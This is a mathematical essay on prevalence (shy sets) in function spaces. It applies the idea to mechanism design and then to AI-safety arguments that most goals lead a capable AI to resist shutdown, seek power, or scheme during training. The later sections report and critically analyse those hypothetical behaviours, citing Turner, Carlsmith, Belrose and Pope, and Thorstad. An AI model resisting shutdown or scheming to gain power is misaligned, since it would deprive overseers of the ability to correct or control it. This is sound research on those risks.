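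1. Changing f by at most ε changes M(f) by at most ε, so M is a Lipschitz function on C(X). By Aronszajn's theorem, outside a Gaussian-null set M has a derivative in every direction.
2. If p is a best lottery for f, then M(f + tg) is at least M(f) plus t times the expected value of g under p, for every g and every positive or negative t. If M has a derivative at f in the direction g, it must therefore equal that expected value.
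3. If q is also a best lottery for f, then g has the same expected value under p and q for every continuous g, and so p = q.

Almost every utility function thus has exactly one best lottery in D. Since the exceptions form a Gaussian-null set, the best lottery is unique with probability one under every non-degenerate Gaussian prior on C(X). When D consists of the lotteries that yield one outcome for certain, this result is the theorem about unique best outcomes.

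### Ties between outcomes

A utility function on n outcomes gives two of them the same utility only if it lies in one of n(n − 1)/2 hyperplanes, one for each pair. Almost every utility function therefore ranks all the outcomes strictly, and each of the n! strict rankings comes from an open set of functions. Countably many outcomes have only countably many pairs, so almost every utility function still has no ties, whether the space contains all sequences or only bounded ones.

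On [0,1], the answer is reversed. A continuous function that takes no value twice must be strictly increasing or strictly decreasing, and such functions are shy. So almost every continuous utility function has tied outcomes, and in fact uncountably many tied pairs. If f is higher at b than at two points a and c on either side of b, then f takes every value between f(b) and the larger of f(a) and f(c) on each side of b. If f is instead lower at b than at both points, the same argument applies to −f.

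For every n, almost every continuous utility function ranks the outcomes 0, 1/n, 2/n, ..., 1 strictly. Since a countable union of shy sets is shy, almost every continuous utility function has no ties between rational outcomes, so refining the grid does not reveal the uncountably many ties that the function has elsewhere.

By contrast, having ties is neither exceptional nor typical among continuously differentiable functions. Every function close enough to x in C¹([0,1]) has a positive slope everywhere and therefore no ties, so the set of functions without ties is not shy. The set of functions with ties is not shy either, because it contains a ball, for example around −(x − 1/2)².

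For a fixed set of outcomes, whether almost every utility function has ties (distinct outcomes with equal utility) can depend on how smooth the functions must be. Repeatedly keeping only the first and last tenths of each interval, starting with [0,1], leaves a Cantor set K. Its box-counting dimension is log 2/log 10, or about 0.30, which means that covering K with intervals of length ε takes about ε^(−0.30) of them. According to Hunt and colleagues, almost every continuously differentiable map from Rⁿ to Rᵐ is one-to-one on a compact set of box-counting dimension d if m > 2d. Here m = 1 and 2d is about 0.60, so almost every continuously differentiable utility function on the line has no ties in K, although K is uncountable. But almost every continuous function maps K onto a set that contains an interval. If such a function were one-to-one on K, its inverse would be continuous and would map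 that interval onto an interval inside K, but K contains no intervals. So almost every continuous utility function has ties in K.

The same theorem of Hunt and colleagues also applies to several utility functions together. The interval [0,1] has dimension 1, so almost every continuously differentiable map to R³ is one-to-one on it. If three people evaluate the outcomes in [0,1], then for almost every triple of continuously differentiable utility functions, no two outcomes are tied for all three people.

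### How often is a given outcome best?

For any outcome x strictly between 0 and 1, the functions in C¹([0,1]) whose best outcome is x form a shy set. Such a function must have zero derivative at x. Adding λt to a function f(t) changes its derivative at x by λ, so the sum can be maximal at x for at most one λ.

In C([0,1]), they do not. Let K be a compact set of continuous functions, and let ω(δ) be the largest difference between f(s) and f(t) for any f in K and any s and t at most δ apart. By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, ω(δ) tends to zero with δ. Add the function

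v(t) = −ω(|t − x|) − |t − x|

to every member of K. Moving from x to t can raise f by at most ω(|t − x|), but it lowers v by more than that. So every function in K + v has x as its only best outcome. The functions with this property contain a translate of every compact set and are therefore not shy.

The graph of v has a peak at x, and if the peak is sharp enough, a small tilt does not move it. For example, −√|t − 1/2| + at is maximal at t = 1/2 for every a between −√2 and √2. The smooth function −(t − 1/2)² + at is maximal at t = 1/2 + a/2 when a is between −1 and 1, so any tilt moves the best outcome.

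Almost every function in C([0,1]) has exactly one best outcome. Sorting these functions by their best outcomes gives uncountably many disjoint sets, none of which is shy, so the countable chain condition fails. Any prior gives positive probability to at most countably many of these sets, so an outcome may have zero probability of being best even though its set is not shy.

In C¹([0,1]), only the endpoints are best for a non-shy set of functions. The functions with a negative slope everywhere form an open set, and all of them are maximal at 0. Likewise, those with a positive slope everywhere form an open set and are maximal at 1. Each interior outcome is best for only a shy set of functions, so for any countable set of interior outcomes, almost every function has its best outcome elsewhere. But the functions whose best outcome is somewhere in the interior form a non-shy set, since they contain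 a ball around −(t − 1/2)².

### Valuations that depend on other people's information

One theorem about generic utility functions concerns several people at once. Suppose two firms bid for an oil field, and each has private information, called its signal, that would also affect the other's estimate of the field's value. A mechanism asks the agents for their signals, selects an alternative and sets payments. It is ex post incentive compatible if telling the truth is optimal for each agent whatever the others' signals are, provided the others also tell the truth. Such a mechanism does not depend on what the agents believe about one another, unlike the bets that extract a bidder's surplus. Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006), in *The Limits of ex post Implementation*, show that for generic valuations with multidimensional signals, any such mechanism that does not randomize must select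 the same alternative whatever the signals are.

The simplest smooth case shows why. It has two agents, with signals s₁ and s₂ in [0,1], and two alternatives, a and b. Agent i values a more than b by the amount μᵢ(s₁, s₂), and we assume that the derivative of μᵢ with respect to agent i's own signal is never zero.

1. An agent's payment can depend on the agent's own signal only through the alternative selected, since otherwise the agent would report whichever signal secures the same alternative more cheaply. So agent 1 pays some price difference τ₁(s₂) for a instead of b, and agent 2 pays τ₂(s₁).
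2. If the rule is not constant, some surface separates the signals that lead to a from those that lead to b. On this surface both agents are indifferent, so μ₁ = τ₁(s₂) and μ₂ = τ₂(s₁).
3. Suppose that the price differences are smooth. Since both equations describe the same surface, their gradients are parallel. In particular, ∇₁μ₁ is parallel to ∇₁μ₂ − ∇τ₂(s₁), where ∇₁ is the vector of derivatives with respect to the two coordinates of s₁.
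4. Now fix s₁ and move s₂ along the surface. This usually changes ∇₁μ₁ and ∇₁μ₂, but ∇τ₂(s₁) stays the same. Every point on this curve therefore gives another equation that the same vector ∇τ₂(s₁) must satisfy.

The five unknowns are the two coordinates of s₁, the value of τ₂ at s₁ and the two entries of the gradient of τ₂ there. Six points on the curve already give six equations, one more than the number of unknowns. This conflict does not arise with one-dimensional signals, because any two non-zero numbers are parallel.

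To turn this count into a statement about prevalence, one can choose six points on the curve that have different rational values in one coordinate. For each choice of these values, the points' other coordinates add six unknowns, and the condition that the points lie on the curve adds six equations, giving twelve equations in eleven unknowns. Adding a polynomial of degree at most 11 to μ₂ can change its value and gradient independently at any six distinct points. The transversality theorem that Hunt and colleagues use then implies that the equations have no solution for Lebesgue almost every choice of the polynomial's coefficients. Since there are only countably many choices of the rational values, for every admissible μ₁ the twice continuously differentiable μ₂ that allow a non-constant rule with smooth price differences form a shy set.

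This derivation assumes smooth prices, two agents and two alternatives. The published theorem is more general, but it holds generically in a sense that does not necessarily imply prevalence. In *Generic Impossibility of Partial Ex Post Implementation with General Utility Functions*, Hashimoto (2008) describes that sense as topological, with Jehiel and colleagues counting two valuations as close if their values and their derivatives up to some order are close. He proves that, for a residual set of utility functions under the largest-gap distance, only constant rules are possible, up to exceptions on the boundary of the signal space. A residual set can be shy, so neither description by itself implies a result for almost every utility function.

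Hashimoto also drops the assumption that utility is linear in money. Utility functions that are linear in money form a nowhere dense set in his larger space, so a theorem about generic functions of that kind does not imply his result. To prove his result, he approximates utility functions by piecewise linear ones and adds a small product of terms in the two agents' signals. As one agent's signal changes, this product rotates the other's indifference curve, which is the conflict in step 4. He then shows that the utility functions that allow a non-constant rule form a countable union of closed sets without interior.

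The parallel-gradient condition is necessary but not sufficient. In a companion note, *Posterior Implementation vs Ex-Post Implementation* (2006), Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues consider two bidders for one object. Bidder 1 values it at p₁ + c₁c₂ and bidder 2 at p₂ + c₁c₂, where each bidder i knows pᵢ and cᵢ. Let a mean that bidder 1 gets the object and b that bidder 2 does. The equations have solutions here. For example, bidder 1 could face the price 1 − p₂ for winning instead of losing, and bidder 2 the price 1 − p₁. Both are then indifferent on the surface

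p₁ + p₂ + c₁c₂ = 1.

But the gradients point in opposite directions. Above the surface both bidders want to win, and below it both want to lose, so anywhere off the surface, giving the object to either bidder leaves one of them dissatisfied.

An ordinary second-price auction can still have an equilibrium in this example. As Jehiel and colleagues explain, a bidder in that equilibrium has no reason to change a bid after learning the other's bid, since many signals lead to the same bid, but might regret the bid after learning the other's signal.

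They credit Bikhchandani with observing that a non-constant rule becomes possible in the example if the seller may keep the object. Under one such rule, the seller sells the object to bidder 1 at a price of 1 if p₁ + c₁c₂ > 1, and otherwise keeps it. Bidder 2 never receives or pays anything, and so has no reason to lie.

This rule works because bidder 2 does not care whether bidder 1 or the seller has the object. Valuations with this indifference form a proper closed subspace of the space of all continuous valuations, and that subspace is shy. In *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, Jehiel and Moldovanu (1999) similarly treat private values, where each agent's valuation depends only on that agent's own signal, as a non-generic exception to their impossibility result for efficient mechanisms. Yet for many goods it is reasonable to assume that losing bidders do not care who owns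 the object, and all the valuations in a model that assumes this lie in the shy set.

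## From prevalence to claims about most possible goals

Realistic valuations can thus lie in a shy set. This matters for a type of argument about artificial intelligence (AI): most possible goals would lead a capable system to do certain things, such as resisting shutdown, so a future system will probably do them. If there are infinitely many possible outcomes, prevalence is one way to make "most possible goals" precise. The argument then has three premises:

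1. The goals that an agent could have are the points of a function space, such as C(X) for an infinite compact metric space X of outcomes.
2. Almost every point has some property P, such as favouring actions that prevent shutdown.
3. The process that produces the agent gives every shy set of goals probability zero.

It follows that the agent has P with probability one. But Stinchcombe proved that every probability distribution on an infinite-dimensional space gives probability one to some shy set, so no process satisfies the last premise, that the process gives probability zero to every shy set. The argument needs a weaker premise, that the process gives probability zero, or nearly zero, to the particular shy set of goals that lack P. One must check this separately for each property and process.

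### Who argues from most goals

These arguments usually start from Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that some aims, such as survival and acquiring resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. *Institutional AI* (2026) goes further, claiming that such aims appear in advanced systems "regardless of final objectives".

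Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* about agents that move between finitely many states and receive a reward in each. Permuting a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way produces a set of reward functions. They count one action as better than another for "most" reward functions if, in every such set, at least as many reward functions favour the first action as favour the second.

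In their main example, the agent can enter a shutdown state that it can never leave, or one of two rooms. The right room has two states in which the agent can stay forever. The left room has one such state and another that the agent can occupy at most every second step. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent maximizes its average reward over time, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. If the rewards are independent and uniform on [0,1], shutdown is best with probability 113/480, or about 24%. Its reward must be higher than those of the three other states in which the agent can stay, which happens with probability 1/4, and also higher than the average reward of the two states in the left room.

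In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) assumes finitely many outcomes and draws the agent's utility function at random. The distribution must treat all outcomes alike, give every set of positive volume positive probability, and give the constant functions probability zero. Tarsney proves that such an agent is more likely to choose an option that makes strictly more lotteries available. But he also finds that one often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals.

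Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* applies a counting argument to training. A schemer is an AI that behaves well during training to gain power later. Many goals could motivate this, whereas other systems need fairly specific goals to earn high reward. So, other things equal, one should expect training to select a schemer. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that similar reasoning would lead one to expect neural networks to memorize their training data and fail on new data, which they usually do not.

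Belrose and Pope also question whether an AI has a goal that one could vary without changing the rest of the system. They imagine a hospital planner that uses a language model to generate operation plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The planner's behaviour also depends on which plans the language model generates, so the classifier's score is not simply the planner's goal. If Belrose and Pope are right, a point of C(X) may poorly describe what training produces, which casts doubt on the first premise.

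Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that counting permutations reveals little about how an agent will behave. He replaces the shutdown state in Turner and colleagues' example with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has 100 states and the rewards are again independent and uniform, there is about a 97% chance that the agent does best there. The theorem would then predict that agents tend to enter Dreamland, even though a sophisticated agent might value all of Dreamland's states much as it values shutdown. Thorstad also reports Gallow's conclusion, in "Instrumental divergence", that showing agents will seek power in a problematic sense requires more substantive assumptions about them.

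*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes the more general objection that "random" has no meaning until one specifies how to sample. As of October 2026, neither this essay nor the work of Turner and colleagues, Tarsney, Thorstad, or Belrose and Pope defines "most" by prevalence. Turner and colleagues and Tarsney don't need to, because they work with finitely many states or outcomes, where the shy sets are exactly the sets of volume zero.

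### Goals that favour shutdown

A shy set contains no ball, so if all the goals in some ball lack a property, it is false that almost every goal has it.

Thorstad gives a reward function that favours shutdown in Turner and colleagues' example. It assigns 3 to shutdown, 2 to each of the two states in the left room, 1 to each of the two in the right room, and 0 to the starting state and the entrances to the rooms. With a discount factor of 0.9, and values multiplied by 1 − 0.9 so that the weights on the rewards add up to 1, shutdown is worth 2.7, the left room 1.62 and the right room 0.81. Changing every reward by less than 1/2 changes each value by less than 1/2, so shutdown's lead of 1.08 over the left room shrinks by less than 1. All the reward functions within this range therefore favour shutdown, and they form a set of positive volume. This makes "almost every reward function disfavours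 shutdown" false, although the theorem about permutations is still true.

The same obstacle arises in C(X) for any choice between two options A and B. Let A and B also stand for the sets of lotteries available to the agent after each choice, and suppose both sets are convex and closed under limits. Changing a utility function by at most ε changes the highest expected utility under each option by at most ε. So if B is strictly better under one utility function, it is also strictly better under every function in some ball around that one. Therefore, A is at least as good as B under almost every utility function only if it is at least as good under every utility function.

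This happens exactly when A contains B. If some lottery q in B lies outside A, the Hahn–Banach theorem gives a continuous function whose expected value is higher under q than under any lottery in A. Tarsney uses the finite-dimensional version of this argument, and inclusion is the simplest of his definitions of power. Another requires only that A contain a copy of B with the outcomes relabelled, much as Turner and colleagues' theorems do. If A contains such a copy but not B itself, every utility function in some ball favours B, so these results have no counterpart in terms of prevalence.

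Prevalence is more useful for strict preferences. Suppose that A lets the agent choose any lottery in B and then, with some fixed probability ε > 0, replace its result with whatever outcome the agent likes. Suppose also that no lottery in B gives any outcome for certain. Almost every utility function f has exactly one best outcome x*. Even the best lottery in B sometimes yields something worse than x*, so a chance of replacing its result with x* raises expected utility. For almost every f, the agent therefore strictly prefers A. Similarly, Tarsney shows that with finitely many outcomes, if B lies in the interior of A, an agent with any nonconstant utility function prefers A.

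However, this power has no downside, and Tarsney notes that most if not all real choices involve trade-offs. Suppose that A also carries a fixed probability c > 0 of some bad outcome z, while B contains a lottery that never comes within a distance r of z. Let f be −1 at z, rise steadily to 0 at distance r, and stay 0 beyond that. Then A is worth at most −c and B is worth 0, so every utility function within c/2 of f assigns B a higher value than A. This holds however small c is and however much power A gives. Thorstad makes a similar point about money. It would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

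Almost no utility function assigns the same expected utility to two given distinct lotteries, so almost every agent would care whether it is shut down, provided that shutdown changes the lottery it faces. But the preference for shutdown and the preference against it each hold throughout some ball of utility functions, so prevalence cannot be used to determine which one the agent would have.

### Percentages of goals

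The lower and upper densities of Hunt and colleagues do not give a percentage, such as 90%, that could replace "almost every goal". Let S be a Borel set of utility functions in C(X) that corresponds to a set of preferences. If both S and its complement contain a ball, then S has lower density 0 and upper density 1.

1. Let S contain the ball of radius r around f. Since S contains all positive multiples of its members, it also contains the ball of radius ar around af, for every a > 0.
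2. Let μ be a probability measure on a compact set K, and choose R so large that every member of K is less than R away from zero. If a = R/r, adding af to the members of K moves them all into the ball of radius R around af, which lies in S.
3. The translate S − af therefore contains K and has probability 1 under μ. Since μ was arbitrary, the upper density of S is 1.
4. The complement of S also contains all positive multiples of its members. So for every μ, some translate of the complement has probability 1, and the same translate of S has probability 0. The lower density of S is therefore 0.

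In the game from the earlier sections, the adversary wins by starting from a goal with very strong preferences. Suppose every function within 1/2 of f favours shutdown and the random perturbations never exceed 1. Then every function within 3/2 of 3f favours shutdown, so if the adversary starts from 3f, no perturbation can change the preference.

The proof also works in Rⁿ. In Turner and colleagues' example, the reward functions that favour shutdown fill about 24% of the unit cube, but in the whole of R⁸ they have lower density 0 and upper density 1. The 24% figure depends on choosing the cube, which gives every state the same range of rewards. If the reward for shutdown were uniform on [0,10] and the others were still uniform on [0,1], shutdown would be best with probability about 92%.

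### Goals that match ours

Suppose a non-constant function u in C(X) describes what humans want. The utility functions that represent the same preferences over lotteries all lie in the plane spanned by u and the constant function 1. This plane is a proper closed subspace of C(X), so it is shy, and almost no goal exactly matches ours.

But almost no goal exactly matches any other given goal either, such as making as many paperclips as possible. The slightest difference also counts as a mismatch in this result. In one of Thorstad's examples, a system is misaligned because it slightly overvalues situations in which humans drink green tea.

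Approximate matches are not negligible. Suppose that f is within ε of u at every outcome, and that an agent chooses the available lottery with the highest expected value of f. Replacing f with u changes the expected value of any lottery by at most ε, so the expected value of u under the agent's choice is at most 2ε below that under any other available lottery. If u ranges from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, humans lose at most 0.02 compared with the best choice. The functions within ε of u form a ball, which is not shy, so it is false that almost every goal would lead to a large loss.

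This requires f to be close to u at every outcome. Suppose f equals u except in a tiny region around some terrible outcome z, where f rises to 2 although u is 0. An agent that can bring about z will do so, and humans lose as much as possible. The region can be so small that training never includes an outcome in it. Thorstad recounts a simpler case of goals that diverge outside training. An agent had learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it started collecting them and ignoring the chests.

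### Functions that networks compute

Suppose that a neural network with a fixed architecture (arrangement of units and connections) computes an agent's utility function. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine which function it computes. The possible utility functions form a shy set in C(X).

1. Suppose that the network has m weights and that each unit applies a continuous function to its input. The output then depends continuously on the weights and the outcome together. Since X is compact, a small change to the weights changes the output by a small amount at all outcomes at once. The map from Rᵐ to C(X) is therefore continuous.
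2. The weight vectors of length at most N form a compact set, so the functions that they give form a compact set too, and compact sets in C(X) are shy.
3. Letting N run through 1, 2, 3, ... covers all weight vectors. Since a countable union of shy sets is shy, the functions that this architecture can compute form a shy set.
4. If each unit uses a function from some fixed finite list, there are only countably many architectures. All of them together therefore still give a shy set.

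So almost every continuous utility function cannot be computed by any such network. A digital computer can represent even fewer functions, because each weight can take only finitely many values. More generally, there are only countably many computer programs, and every countable set in C(X) is shy, so the goals that programs can compute exactly form a shy set.

The universal approximation theorem shows that the network-computable functions are nevertheless dense in C(X) if X is a compact subset of Rⁿ and the list includes a suitable function such as max(0, t). Every ball of goals then contains some that a network can compute, including balls of goals that favour shutdown and balls of goals that favour avoiding it.

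Prevalent properties can fail often among networks. Consider a network with a single hidden unit, which gives each outcome x in [0,1] the utility

f(x) = w·max(0, ax + b) + c.

Let a, b and w be independent standard normal random variables, and let c be any number. If w is negative, f takes its highest value, c, wherever ax + b is at most zero. This happens on an interval unless ax + b is positive almost everywhere on [0,1], so f has infinitely many best outcomes with probability 5/8. If w is positive, f has infinitely many best outcomes only if ax + b is at most zero on all of [0,1], which makes f constant and happens with probability 3/8. Since w is equally likely to be positive or negative, f has infinitely many best outcomes with probability 1/2, even though almost every function in C([0,1]) has only one.

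Training does not sample functions uniformly, even when only finitely many are possible. Belrose and Pope describe networks that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Each problem has 19,999 possible answers, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions agree with the training data. The fraction of these functions that correctly answer more than half of the remaining problems is too small for standard high-precision software to calculate, yet the trained networks generalize to new problems.

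Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data, so a limit on what they can represent does not explain why normally trained networks succeed on new data. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for errors on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks fit the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Their weights were often close to those that ordinary training finds, but a normally trained network classified 98.5% of the new examples correctly.

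Some commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay argue for counting weight settings instead of functions, because many settings give the same simple function. This could explain why networks generalize. But any distribution over a network's weights gives probability one to the shy set of functions the network can compute, so a result about almost every function in C(X) does not automatically carry over to it.

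### Training noise

One reply treats training as a random perturbation. Suppose training without randomness would produce a goal f, and randomness adds a function p. If the distribution of p is transverse to the set of exceptions, the resulting goal f + p has the prevalent property with probability one, whatever f is.

This reply works only if p is independent of f, or at least has a transverse distribution given f. The noise must also act by adding functions in the right directions. Random starting weights and the random order of training examples change the weights, so their effect on the output depends on the architecture and the other weights. In the network above, if w is negative and ax + b is clearly negative on part of [0,1], there are still infinitely many best outcomes after small changes to a, b, c and w.

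Even suitable noise does not guarantee a property that fails on a ball of goals. If the training target is the centre of a ball of goals that favour shutdown, and the noise is always smaller than the ball's radius, the agent favours shutdown with probability one.

### Adding the probe to the network

A second reply is to restrict the claim to a finite-dimensional family that contains a probe for the property. The functions a network computes usually do not form a vector space, so the earlier theorem about such families does not apply directly, but one can often add the probe to the architecture.

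For example, we can add a direct connection from the input to the output of the network above, so that it computes f(x) + λx. For any fixed a, b, c and w, the best outcome is unique for all but at most countably many λ. So if λ has a density conditional on the other weights, the best outcome is unique with probability one.

The reply therefore requires an assumption about how training sets λ. If training always sets λ to zero, the probability of a tie is again 1/2. Rounding λ can also give ties a positive probability. Suppose the computer stores λ in 8 bits and all 256 possible values, including zero, are equally likely, while a, b and w are still normal. Ties then have positive probability only when λ = 0, so their overall probability is 1/512. The proof with a probe gives no such estimate, since it only shows that certain sets have measure zero.

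### Choosing a prior

The remaining reply is to state a probability distribution over goals, which then has to be defended, and calculate the probability of P directly. Prevalence is then irrelevant unless a proof that P is prevalent also applies to that distribution, as a proof with a probe sometimes does.

Tarsney's conditions on a random utility function are meant to express ignorance about an agent's goals, but they do not extend to C([0,1]). Most permutations of the outcomes in [0,1] turn continuous functions into discontinuous ones, so suppose the distribution only has to stay the same under every continuous one-to-one map of [0,1] onto itself. Such a map can send any two points s < t inside the interval to any other two, so the probability that f(s) and f(t) differ by more than ε must be the same for all such pairs. Since f is continuous, this probability tends to zero as t approaches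 s, so it is zero for every pair. This holds for every ε > 0, so f is constant with probability one, which contradicts Tarsney's requirement that the constant functions have probability zero.

His condition that every set of positive volume has positive probability also needs a substitute. No distribution on C([0,1]) gives positive probability to every Borel set that is not shy, because the countable chain condition fails, but some distributions give every ball positive probability.

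*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* uses Bertrand's paradox to show how much the choice of distribution matters. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints uniformly on the circle, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint uniformly on a random radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint uniformly in the disc.

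All three methods give probability zero to the same sets of chords, such as the chords through the centre, so a claim about almost every chord would avoid the paradox. In C(X), however, reasonable distributions can differ in which sets have probability zero. For example, the set of continuous functions that have a derivative somewhere has probability zero under some Gaussian priors but not others.

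One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay says that most goals are misaligned under every reasonable-seeming distribution over goals. Another recalls an experiment in which a system trained to collect a coin at the right end of a video-game level learned to go right instead. Placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to correct this. So a distribution over the goals that training produces must depend on the training data.

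Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations of a reward function may be more likely than others. They argue that, without further information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking under the conditions of their theorems. But they add that we do have further information, because AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function.
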